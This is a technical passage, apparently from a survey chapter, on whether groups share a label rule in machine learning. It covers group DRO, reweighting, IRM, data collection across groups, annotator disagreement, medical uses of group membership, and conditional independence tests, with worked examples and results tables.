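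The inferred groups and the penalty help before the last layer is refitted, but afterwards the version without a penalty is just as good. In a similar comparison on CivilComments, refitting reduced the spread between variants from 10.0 points to 0.3. The group-labelled validation data used for refitting matter much more. On Waterbirds, Wang, Li and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% when they refitted on the validation data, but only 73.8% when they refitted on group-balanced training data.

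## What happens to training when groups follow different label rules

A developer with recorded groups doesn't have to search for invariant features. A simpler use of the groups is to change how much each one counts in training. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its group, usually one divided by the group's share of the data, so that all groups count equally. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

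$$\min_f \max_g R^g(f) = \min_f \max_{q} \sum_g q_g R^g(f)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the maximum over $q$ puts all the weight on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues train with the second form. At each step, their algorithm draws an example, multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to training time.

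If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the group DRO solution is among the minimisers of the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights, so reweighting could in principle replace group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while reweighting gives 1.0 for any choice of weights.

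They compared the methods after tuning each one for worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Equal group weights, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points below ERM's.

### Why the methods agree under covariate shift

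Under covariate shift, ERM with unlimited data and a flexible enough model is already optimal in every group. The resulting predictor therefore also has the lowest reweighted loss and the lowest worst-group loss, so ERM, reweighting and group DRO have this solution in common. (Group DRO may have others, because it doesn't reward improvements outside the worst group.)

Waterbirds satisfies covariate shift if the group is the background, so the large differences there must come from limited data or limited models. Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show both. With default settings, ERM and group DRO fitted the CelebA training set almost perfectly in every group, and both got 41.1% of the worst group right at test time. Once a network fits every training example, all the group losses are close to zero and the group weights hardly matter.

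A strong penalty on large weights stops the network from fitting every training image, so it has to get some wrong. On Waterbirds, the penalised ERM network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 90.5%.

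*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) treats both kinds of method as forms of reweighting and tries to explain why they fail. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large empirical study in which reweighting was no better than ERM on most real datasets. According to that study, reweighting had looked better in earlier work because researchers had not tuned ERM enough.

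### Two groups with identical features

When groups follow different label rules, the methods give different results even with unlimited data. Suppose every example has the same $x$. Group A makes up 90% of the data. The label is 1 for 90% of group A and 40% of group B. This is an extreme case of outcome shift, where something unobserved changes the label probabilities.

A group-blind predictor has to give everyone the same number $p$. If a share $m_g$ of group $g$ has the label 1, the squared loss in that group is

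$$R^g(p) = m_g(1 - m_g) + (p - m_g)^2$$

The first term, 0.09 in group A and 0.24 in group B, is noise that no predictor can remove. The second term is the error added by predicting something other than the group's own rate.

| Method | Prediction | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.85 | 0.0925 | 0.4425 | 0.1275 |
| Equal group weights | 0.65 | 0.1525 | 0.3025 | 0.1675 |
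| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Group-aware predictor | 0.9 in A, 0.4 in B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.105 |

ERM predicts the overall rate, which is nearly right for A and far too high for B. Group DRO puts 80% of the weight on B and 20% on A, which makes the two losses equal and gives a prediction of 0.5. That prediction has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever the label is, so it is no better than ignoring the data. V-REx, which penalises unequal losses, approaches the same prediction as its penalty grows.

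Exact IRM has no solution here. Any representation of a constant $x$ is constant, so the classifier outputs the same number in both groups, but the optimal number is 0.9 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

IRMv1 always returns a predictor because it replaces the constraint with a penalty. For a constant prediction $c$, the gradient in group $g$ is $2c(c - m_g)$, which is zero in both groups only when $c = 0$. With equal weight on the two group losses, IRMv1 predicts 0.58 at a penalty weight of 1 and 0.04 at a weight of 10. As the penalty weight grows, it moves towards predicting that nobody has the label, although 85% of people do. If the developer codes the labels as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a prediction of 0 means even odds, so the meaning of the limit depends on the coding.

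The group-aware predictor has a lower loss in both groups than any of the others. ERM's average loss is 0.0225 higher because it ignores the group. None of the training methods can remove that difference, because $x$ doesn't contain the missing information; they can only lower one group's loss by raising the other's.

### When extra examples from a rare group help

Suppose the developer collects more examples from group B to reduce its high loss. If B grows to half of the data, ERM predicts 0.65, which lowers B's loss from 0.4425 to 0.3025 but raises A's from 0.0925 to 0.1525. However many examples the developer collects, a shared prediction can improve for B only by getting worse for A. If both groups had the label 90% of the time, an extra example from either would improve the estimate for both.

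The invariance assumption also matters for data collection. If the groups share a label rule, examples from a rare group help the model learn regions of $x$ where the common group has few examples, without reducing accuracy on the common group if the model is flexible enough.

Whether two groups share a rule can depend on the task. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained models on different subgroups of US census data and tested how well each predicted the labels of Black women, the least represented group. For income, models trained on other groups did about as well as those trained on Black women. For public health coverage and travel time to work, the choice of training group mattered. So data about other groups can make up for a shortage of data about Black women when predicting income, but less so in the other two tasks.

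More data also fails to help if the labels are wrong in one group. *Representation Matters* (2021) studies how each group's share of the training data affects accuracy, and warns that the best mix for predicting misleading labels does not serve the real goal. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) gives an example in which collecting more data seemed to close the gap between men and women in true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model finds), but the gap widened when measured against the correct labels.

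### Introspective self-play

Liu and colleagues assume a shared label rule when they develop introspective self-play, a method for choosing which examples to label. In active learning, a model trained on a small labelled sample selects further examples from an unlabelled pool, usually the ones it is least certain about. This should favour rare groups, which have few examples in the labelled sample, unless the model discards whatever distinguishes rare examples from common ones. A network trained only to predict the label may do so, and it then places both in the same region of its representation and makes confident predictions for both.

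The remedy is to add a second output that predicts whether an example belongs to an under-represented group ($b = 1$) or not ($b = 0$). Both outputs use the same representation $h(x)$. Liu and colleagues prove that in a model that minimises the combined loss,

$$\beta_b^\top h(x) + \beta_0 = \log \frac{p(x \mid b=1)}{p(x \mid b=0)} + \log \frac{p(b=1)}{p(b=0)}$$

where $\beta_b$ and $\beta_0$ are the weights and offset of the second output. The representation must therefore retain how typical $x$ is of the rare groups. It follows that two examples that differ greatly in this respect cannot be close together in the representation.

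This is consistent with the invariance assumption, which allows $z$ to contain information about the group. Keeping more of that information can even make the assumption easier to satisfy. Keeping it would conflict with $Z \perp G$, which methods such as DANN try to impose.

If nobody recorded the groups, "self-play" estimates which examples are under-represented. It trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. For each example, it compares the predictions of models that trained on it with those of models that did not. A large difference suggests that few other examples in the data resemble that one. Liu and colleagues prefer this to using a model's errors, because noisy labels also cause errors.

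They also derive the best mix of groups for a dataset of $n$ examples. Their starting point is a formula for how the expected loss in group $g$ falls as data accumulate:

$$c_g(\alpha_g n)^{-p} + \tau n^{-q} + \delta$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the dataset and $c_g$ is its difficulty. The second term depends on the total amount of data, and $\delta$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data. The best shares satisfy

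$$\alpha_g^* \propto (\gamma_g\, c_g\, \theta_g)^{1/(p+1)}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population. The factor $\theta_g$ is larger for groups that are rare relative to their difficulty, as long as the developer puts some weight on the worst group.

For example, suppose two equally difficult groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, and $p = 1$. To minimize average loss, a developer should still collect 25% of the data from the rare group, because an extra example reduces a group's loss more when that group has few examples. Minimizing the worst group's loss would require collecting 50% from the rare group.

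The formula has no term for a conflict between label rules. In this analysis, training weights each group's loss by its share of the population, not its share of the collected data. In the two-group example, the prediction would then approach 0.85 and B's loss would approach 0.4425, however many examples from B the developer collected.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments and on census records, where the task is to predict high income. The rare groups were women and non-white people with high incomes in the census data, and combinations of identity and toxicity label in CivilComments. Active learning ran for eight rounds, until about half of the available data had labels. The table gives the share of all rare-group examples that each method found, and the worst-group accuracy of a final model trained on the selected data. "Just Train Twice" treats the examples that an ordinary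 model gets wrong as under-represented.

| Method | Groups recorded | Census, rare examples found | Census, worst group | Comments, rare examples found | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Yes | 47.5% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 49.0% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 79.7% | 76.1% | 85.7% | 48.2% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 75.5% | 72.9% | 84.1% | 50.6% |
| Introspective self-play | Yes | 90.7% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 50.6% |
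| ERM | No | 79.1% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 53.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.9% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.1% |
| Introspective self-play | No | 83.9% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 59.7% |

On the comments, the method did better without recorded groups. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the recorded groups leaving out comments when raters disagreed about whether the comments mentioned an identity.

The final models also used reweighting, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of better data. A further comparison tests the two separately, using the mean of average and worst-group accuracy. On the census task, this mean was 69.2% with random data and no reweighting. Better-chosen data alone raised it to 72.0%, reweighting by group alone to 74.6%, and both together to 78.5%.

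On the comments, better-chosen data alone raised the score by at most half a point. With reweighting by the self-play estimate, the score was 77.6% for randomly chosen comments and 75.8% for comments selected by the method without recorded groups, using its preferred uncertainty measure. The evidence that selecting data helps is therefore much stronger for the census task.

### Unbalanced data can be as good as balanced data

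Even when groups share a label rule, equal group sizes are not always best. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analyse a model with two attributes that each produce noisy features. One attribute always equals the label, and the other may be correlated with it. They calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 mixes of the four resulting groups. On balanced test data, the classifier trained on the balanced mix reached 92.1% accuracy, and the classifiers for a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%.

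The same formulas give the change in the mix that would raise accuracy fastest. Pan and colleagues started from unbalanced mixes of four image and text datasets, and accuracy rose faster when they added or removed examples in this direction than when they moved straight towards balance. But they chose starting points where the theory predicted a large difference between the two directions, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. On one synthetic version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with oversampling to a balanced mix and 54.1% with oversampling to the derived mix.

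In this model, one attribute equals the label in every group by construction, so all groups follow the same label rule. Developers therefore can't use the results to decide what mix of data to collect when the rules differ.

A group's share of the training data sometimes hardly affects a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on old patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none of them. Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share: the group was rare in the earlier training data, the model did badly on it at first, or its labels were unbalanced.

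Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the pre-trained model represents the groups differently. They prove a version of this for models where training changes only the last layer. If people with the same label have nearly the same distribution of $z$ in both groups, any classifier on top of $z$ will give them nearly the same distribution of predictions, so changing the groups' shares can't do much to favour one group. This condition is approximate separation, so if base rates differ, a predictor that also uses group membership could still do better on the same $z$.

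*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed increasing numbers of people in the disadvantaged group from several training sets, until none were left. The gap in true positive rates between groups stayed roughly constant. In one set of census tasks, neither group's rate changed, as we would expect if the groups shared a label rule. On a set of chest X-rays, both rates fell slightly, and the disadvantaged group's fell more.

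### When annotators disagree by group

Something close to the two-group example with identical features happens in practice when people from different groups label the same text. The text $x$ is the same for every labeller and doesn't reveal who labelled it.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) divided the annotators of Wikipedia comments by gender, age, education and native language. The share of comments labelled toxic ranged from 11.8% to 16.9% across the eight groups. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) had African American and LGBTQ raters label comments from CivilComments, a standard benchmark for group robustness, and found that raters' identities were related to their labels.

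The direction of the disagreement also varies with the group being discussed, so a single correction to outsiders' ratings would not work for all of them. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders missed harm about as often as they saw harm that members did not.

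Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, drop the assumption that all groups share one label rule. Their model predicts $P(y \mid x, a, t)$, where $a$ is the annotator's group and $t$ is the group that the text is about. It has one component per annotator group and one per target group and adds their outputs, which avoids a separate classifier for every pair of groups. The developer then chooses how much each annotator group's predicted judgement counts. In the experiments, only the targeted group's judgement counted.

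On a hate-speech dataset with four racial groups, the new model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65. A model that used only the target group scored 0.49, and an earlier method that adds the annotator's group to the text scored 0.55. The largest difference between groups in true positive rates was 0.17 for the new model, 0.29 for the target-only model and 0.23 for the earlier method. When a separate program predicted the target group, the F1 scores fell to 0.59, 0.45 and 0.49, in the same order.

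These comparisons don't isolate the value of knowing the annotator's group, because the models also differ in design. Gupta and colleagues' model did slightly better when trained on individual labels instead of one combined label per group. Members of a group disagree with one another, so the group explains only part of the variation in labels.

### Using the group, recording the cause, or accepting a compromise

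A developer who finds that the label rules differ between groups has three options. The simplest is to include group membership as an input to the predictor. This requires knowing the group at test time and having enough data to learn how its rule differs.

The amount of data needed to estimate B's rate separately depends on how much the groups differ. In the two-group example, ERM's prediction for B has a squared error of $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. Estimating B's rate from $n$ of its own examples has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$, which is lower than ERM's with only two examples. If B's true rate were instead 0.85, close to A's 0.9, the pooled prediction would be 0.895, and B's own average would become the better estimate only at 63 examples. For a small group, assuming a shared rule that is slightly wrong can therefore give better predictions than estimating a separate one.

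Shui and colleagues propose a method between these extremes. It trains a predictor for each group while keeping it close to a shared one, then moves the shared predictor towards all the group predictors. On two text datasets, this brought the scores closer to group sufficiency with almost no loss of accuracy. But the final predictor is still shared, and they acknowledge that if the groups' best predictors differ widely, no informative shared predictor can be close to all of them.

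The second option is to record whatever makes the groups differ. In the earlier example of two towns, a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of other people, and half of the people in the first town smoke, compared with a tenth in the second. If the towns are equally large, a model with no features predicts the overall rate of 16% for everyone and has an average squared loss of 0.1344. Adding the town as a feature changes the predictions to 20% and 12% and lowers the loss to 0.1328. Adding smoking instead lowers it to 0.1260, a reduction about five times as large, and adding the town after that doesn't lower it further.

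Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, similarly found that demographics predicted from annotators' survey answers were about as useful for predicting toxicity ratings as the annotators' true demographics. They suggest that demographics may add little information beyond the survey answers.

The third option is to keep a group-blind predictor and decide how to distribute the errors between groups. ERM favours the larger group. Group DRO favours the group with the highest loss, even if most of that loss is noise. In the two-group example, group DRO lowers B's loss by 0.19 and raises A's by 0.16, although A has nine times as many people. Whether that is fair is an ethical question that worst-group accuracy alone cannot settle.

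### Group membership in medicine

The first argument for using group membership in medicine is that it can make predictions more accurate. Pfohl and colleagues note that the most accurate predictions for each group also lead to the best decisions for it if patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it. Diseases can also present differently across groups. Gupta and colleagues note that doctors' standard picture of a heart attack comes from white men, and that women and Black patients often have other or subtler symptoms. A single rule learned mostly from white men could miss these symptoms.

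However, the recorded difference may not reflect a difference in disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines what happens when doctors test some groups less often than others. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain record have a disease in both groups, but doctors test 90% of these patients in one group and 50% in the other, and hospitals record untested patients as healthy. The recorded rates are then 36% and 20%. A group-aware model would learn these rates and underestimate risk most in the undertested group. If the groups are equally large, a group-blind model would predict 28% for both, which is closer to the true 40% for the undertested group.

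Another objection is that the group often stands in for something else. Pfohl and colleagues attribute many health differences between racial and ethnic groups to differences in the social conditions they face. A model that uses race as a substitute for those conditions will be wrong about people whose circumstances are unusual for their group, just as the town was a poor substitute for smoking. Pfohl and colleagues add that even accurate models can worsen disparities, depending on how people act on the predictions.

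These objections aren't always reasons to prefer a group-blind model. A medical image may reveal the group anyway, so a flexible model can learn the same biased rates without a group label. Leaving the group out also doesn't supply the missing cause. The dispute depends partly on whether the groups really differ in disease or only in testing and recording, and we can't tell which from a model's accuracy on the recorded labels.

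### What removing group information costs

Fair representation learning does more than leave out the group label. Like DANN, it trains the representation so that the group is hard to predict from it. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask whether this can help when the goal is accuracy in every group.

They divide the input into features that the disease causes and features that the group causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call fair representation learning effective if it removes group information that ERM would have kept, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the input that helps predict the label at test time.

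Jones and colleagues prove that the method can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. An ideal ERM model keeps the group's features only if they help predict the label given the disease's features. The method is therefore effective only if the group's features help in the training data, and harmless only if they don't help in the test data.

The proof assumes that ERM ignores irrelevant information, as it would with unlimited data. Real networks don't always ignore it. In Waterbirds, for example, networks trained with ERM rely on the background. Removing information could therefore help when data is limited, even if the distribution doesn't change.

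Training a representation to hide the group did not help on medical images in experiments by Jones and colleagues. They did 660 training runs across 11 combinations of dataset and group attribute, using five datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and photographs of the retina. When the training and test images came from the same distribution, models trained this way were no more accurate than models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) for either group in any combination.

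Jones and colleagues then introduced a bias into one group's training data and tested on unaltered data. Removing group information helped the affected group when they had corrupted its images and the group was easy to predict from the image. It helped little when they had changed how common the disease was in the group or corrupted the group's labels. When the group was hard to predict from the image, removing group information substantially lowered accuracy in both groups. They suggest that the signs of the group and of the disease are more closely entangled in that case, so removing the signs of the group also damages those of the disease.

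## How to check the assumption in data

To check the invariance assumption, a developer needs a fixed representation $z = \phi(x)$ and held-out data with labels and recorded groups. The easiest check is to predict the label from $z$ with and without the group and compare the results. Calibration curves can then show where the groups differ, and a formal test can show whether the difference could be due to chance.

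### Predicting with and without the group

The developer freezes $\phi$ and trains two predictors on the same examples, one using only $z$ and the other using both $z$ and $g$. The developer then subtracts the second predictor's log loss on held-out data from the first's. If both predictors are flexible and well trained, this difference estimates $I(Y; G \mid Z)$, the increase in expected log loss from ignoring the group. Recomputing the difference on random resamples of the held-out data gives a confidence interval.

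Pfohl and colleagues tried this on simulated data from their six kinds of shift, with 50,000 training and 20,000 test examples for each. In their outcome-shift data, the label probability at a feature value of −2 is 0.29 in one group and 0.88 in the other, but at 0 it is nearly the same in both (0.52 and 0.50). As the theory predicts, adding group membership generally lowered the log loss for every shift except covariate shift. Sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the true negative rate) are less useful for this comparison because they often moved in opposite directions.

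A violation can be hard to detect when the groups' features hardly overlap. In a seventh simulation, the groups' label rules differ as much as before, but the feature averages −2 in one group and 2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. An example at −2 is then about 3,000 times as likely to come from the first group. Because the feature nearly identifies the group, adding the group to the group-blind predictor makes almost no difference. A developer who finds no difference should also train a classifier to predict the group from $z$. Here the best such classifier is right 98% of the time, a sign that the groups hardly overlap.

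If a predictor is too simple, adding group membership can lower its loss even when the assumption holds. Suppose that at each of two clinics, the risk of a disease is 10% for young and middle-aged patients and 50% for old ones. One clinic's patients are half young and half middle-aged, and the other's are half middle-aged and half old. A straight line fitted to all the patients predicts risks of 0%, 20% and 40% for the three ages. A separate line for each clinic fits the risks perfectly and lowers the squared loss by 0.01, although the clinic adds nothing once we know the age.

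Small groups barely affect the average loss. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its label probability is 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's at the same $z$, adding group membership as an input lowers the average squared loss by only 0.0004. Within the small group, the loss falls by 0.039. The developer should therefore compare the losses in each group separately. But a group-aware predictor may have too few examples to learn the small group's rule, in which case the violation can go undetected even in this comparison.

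### Comparing calibration curves

For the second check, the developer bins the held-out examples by the group-blind predictor's score and plots the share of positive labels in each bin for each group. If $z$ satisfies the assumption and the predictor predicts as well as $z$ allows, the curves coincide. If the curves differ, the plot shows at which scores and in which direction.

A poor predictor can separate the curves even if $z$ satisfies the assumption. In the earlier X-ray example, the smudge implies the same risk of pneumonia at both hospitals. A model that ignores the smudge would give every patient the overall rate of 28%, but 40% of patients at hospital 1 and 16% at hospital 2 have pneumonia. The bins can also create a gap. If a bin covers scores from 0.2 to 0.4, and one group's scores are mostly near 0.22 and the other's near 0.38, the curves will differ by about 16 points in that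 bin even if every score is right. If only 30 members of a group fall into a bin, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

The curves can also coincide when $z$ violates the assumption. Suppose the two groups are equally large and $z$ has two values, equally common in each group. In group A, the label has probability 0.6 at the first value and 0.4 at the second, and in group B the reverse. The best group-blind score is then 0.5 for everyone, and half of each group has the label, so the curves coincide. Comparing losses would reveal the violation, because the group-aware predictor has a lower loss.

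Sometimes a calculation shows in advance that no score can pass. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, expand the information that a score $R$ and the label together carry about the group in two ways, which gives

$$I(Y; G \mid R) = I(R; G \mid Y) + I(Y; G) - I(R; G)$$

The first term on the right is never negative. Since the model computes $R$ from $z$, $R$ cannot carry more information about the group than $z$ does. It follows that

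$$I(Y; G \mid R) \ge I(Y; G) - I(Z; G)$$

So if the label carries more information about the group than $z$ does, every score computed from $z$ violates group sufficiency. In the X-ray example, the label carries 0.053 bits about the hospital and the smudge carries 0.147, so this comparison does not rule out the smudge. A feature present in 30% of patients at hospital 1 and 25% at hospital 2 carries only 0.002 bits, so no score based on that feature alone could satisfy group sufficiency, however the feature relates to pneumonia.

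### Why conditional independence tests need assumptions

A conditional independence test takes $y$, $g$ and $z$ for each example and either rejects $Y \perp G \mid Z$ or does not. Its false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the condition when it is true, and developers usually want this to be at most 5%. Its power is the probability of rejecting the condition when it is false.

If $z$ has only a few values, the developer can easily test at each value whether the label depends on the group. If $z$ is continuous, the same value almost never occurs twice, so the developer has to compare examples with similar values. This works only if the label probabilities change smoothly enough with $z$.

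*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this difficulty is unavoidable. If $z$ is continuous and a test's false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence, its power is at most $\alpha$ against every distribution that violates it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, such a test has no more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for any sample size and covers the comparison of two groups' label probabilities.

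*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a test can go wrong, in which two measurements each equal the thirtieth decimal place of a number $C$ plus independent noise. The measurements are strongly correlated, and $C$ looks irrelevant to anyone who doesn't know to check that digit. But $C$ explains the whole correlation, so the measurements are conditionally independent given $C$. A test that never reports a violation in such cases must also miss real violations.

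The theorem does not make testing pointless. It means that a developer has to exclude some distributions in advance, for example by assuming that a person's risk does not depend on the thirtieth decimal place of their blood pressure. Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, whose assumptions are easier to judge. It uses two regressions on $z$, one to predict the label and one to predict the group. For each example, it multiplies the two prediction errors:

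$$r_i = \big(y_i - \hat y(z_i)\big)\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big), \qquad T = \sqrt{n}\; \frac{\text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_i)}$$

If the group adds nothing, the errors are uncorrelated and $T$ is approximately standard normal, so the developer rejects that assumption when $T$ is below −1.96 or above 1.96. The approximation mainly requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional averages, to shrink faster than $1/n$.

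### How the tests fail in practice

The generalised covariance measure depends on an average over all values of $z$, so it misses violations that cancel. In the example where groups A and B have opposite label probabilities, the average product is zero. He and colleagues study a kernel test that can detect such violations by giving more weight to pairs of examples with similar $z$. The developer has to choose how close two values of $z$ must be to count as similar. If the range is too wide, the violations cancel again, and if it is too narrow, there are too few examples to compare.

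False positives come mainly from errors in the regressions. If both regressions are wrong in the same region of $z$, their errors are correlated there, and the test counts that correlation as dependence on the group. In two experiments by He and colleagues, the false positive rates were 21% and 10%. The higher rate occurred when the same components of $z$ determined both the averages and the dependence being tested. Choosing the kernel to maximise power can make this worse, because the chosen kernel may focus on the region where the regression errors are largest.

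The regressions have to improve as the test set grows. If they stay the same, even a small error in them eventually becomes statistically significant, and the test almost always rejects the assumption.

*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) also found that the remaining difficulty is in what a test has to learn from data. Every method it compared controlled false positives in an idealised "oracle" mode, but most had too many false positives or too little power in more realistic modes. The paper's own method did better, with strong power and few false positives on high-dimensional data.

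A rejection also doesn't show which examples are affected. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) describes a test that compares two conditional averages point by point and returns the region where their confidence intervals don't overlap. The test missed fewer differences than one based on a single overall statistic when the differences were confined to rarely sampled regions. It could help when a rule differs only for an uncommon kind of patient.

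### Why unequal accuracy is not evidence of a violation

Accuracy, which many fairness audits compare across groups, can differ even if the groups share a label rule and the model is as good as possible. In the X-ray example, the best yes-or-no rule predicts pneumonia for patients with the smudge and no pneumonia for the others. At both hospitals, it is right for 70% of patients with the smudge and 90% of those without. Accuracy is still 80% at hospital 1 and 88% at hospital 2, because half of the patients at hospital 1 have the smudge and only a tenth at hospital 2 do.

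Pfohl and colleagues propose weighted evaluations that remove this kind of difference. The developer chooses a control variable $V$, such as the features, and weights the whole population so that $V$ has the same distribution as in group $g$. The test statistic is the group's actual performance minus the weighted population's:

$$T_g = \mathbb{E}[m \mid G = g] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[w_g(V)\, m]}{\mathbb{E}[w_g(V)]}, \qquad w_g(V) = P(G = g \mid V)$$

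Here $m$ is the performance on one example, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weights come from a classifier that predicts the group from $V$. For hospital 1, they are 0.83 for patients with the smudge and 0.36 for the others, so half of the weighted population has the smudge. Accuracy on this population is 80%, the same as in hospital 1, so $T_g$ is zero.

The meaning of a zero depends on the control variable.

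| Control variable | Condition tested | When a group-blind model should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Features $x$ | $Y \perp G \mid X$ | Covariate shift |
| Label $y$ | Separation | Label shift |
| Score $f(x)$ | Group sufficiency | The groups have the same calibration curve |

The simulations matched the table. Controlling for the features removed the differences in log loss between each group and the population only under covariate shift or when the features nearly revealed the group.

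A difference of zero after controlling for the smudge doesn't show that the model is good. A model that predicted no pneumonia for everyone would be 60% accurate at hospital 1 and 84% accurate at hospital 2, and controlling for the smudge would remove the whole difference. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a difference caused by poor fit from one that the best model would also have.

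The statistic can also understate a violation, because the weighted population includes the group. Suppose the smudge implied a 40% risk at hospital 2 instead of 70%, with everything else unchanged. The same rule, applied to hospital 1's mix of patients, would be right 80% of the time under hospital 1's risks and 65% under hospital 2's. But most patients with the smudge are at hospital 1, so the weighted population's accuracy is 77.5% and $T_g$ is only 2.5 points. Weighting hospital 2's patients to match hospital 1's would reveal the full 15-point difference. Pfohl and colleagues avoid such weights because they can become extreme when the groups barely overlap.

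### The checks on census records

Pfohl and colleagues applied all of these checks to census records from California, with six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (950,197 people), and the other was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance (729,432 people). The base rates differed widely between groups. For example, 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people in the data for the first task earned more than $50,000.

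In the health insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the features did not generally explain the differences in performance. The group-blind scores violated sufficiency in nearly every group. In the income task, adding group membership helped less, and the features explained more of the differences. Miscalibration appeared minor in both tasks, so a detectable violation may still be small in practice.

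The income scores violated sufficiency for one group, "Other", which combined several rare categories. It had 8,910 members, under 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not fix the violation, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model with the added feature may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small. A developer who compared only the models with and without this feature could have concluded that group membership made no difference.

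### Errors in the labels

All of these checks use the recorded labels of the people in the dataset. If the labels are wrong at different rates in different groups, or if selection into the dataset depends on both the label and the group, the checks can give the wrong answer however much data there is.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study the case where the probability of a wrong label depends only on the true label and the group. For a label with two values, let $a_g$ be the probability that a healthy person in group $g$ is recorded as sick and $b_g$ the probability that a sick person is recorded as healthy. At any score,

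$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{recorded rate} - a_g}{1 - a_g - b_g}$$

Suppose doctors miss a heart disease in 10% of the men who have it and 40% of the women who have it, and never diagnose it in a healthy person. Among people with a certain score, 36% of each sex have a recorded diagnosis. Calibration curves based on recorded diagnoses agree at that score, but the true rates are 40% for men and 60% for women. The earlier example of undertested patients showed the opposite error, where groups with equal true risks had different recorded rates.

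Zhang and colleagues prove that if a score satisfies sufficiency on the recorded labels but not on the true ones, the label error rates must differ between groups. So a developer who knows that these rates are equal only needs to check sufficiency on the recorded labels. If the rates differ, a score that satisfies sufficiency on the recorded labels will generally fail on the true ones, unless the errors happen to cancel.

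They also propose penalizing the estimated information between the true label and the group given the score, using each group's error rates to correct the estimate. They tested this on eight datasets with seven existing loss functions. The table gives the sufficiency gap on the true labels for two of the datasets, to which they added label errors at known rates.

| Training method | Gap, three-way income task | Gap, two-way income task |
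|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Standard loss with the penalty | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Loss corrected for the known errors | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Corrected loss with the penalty | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| Training on the true labels | 0.003 | 0.013 |

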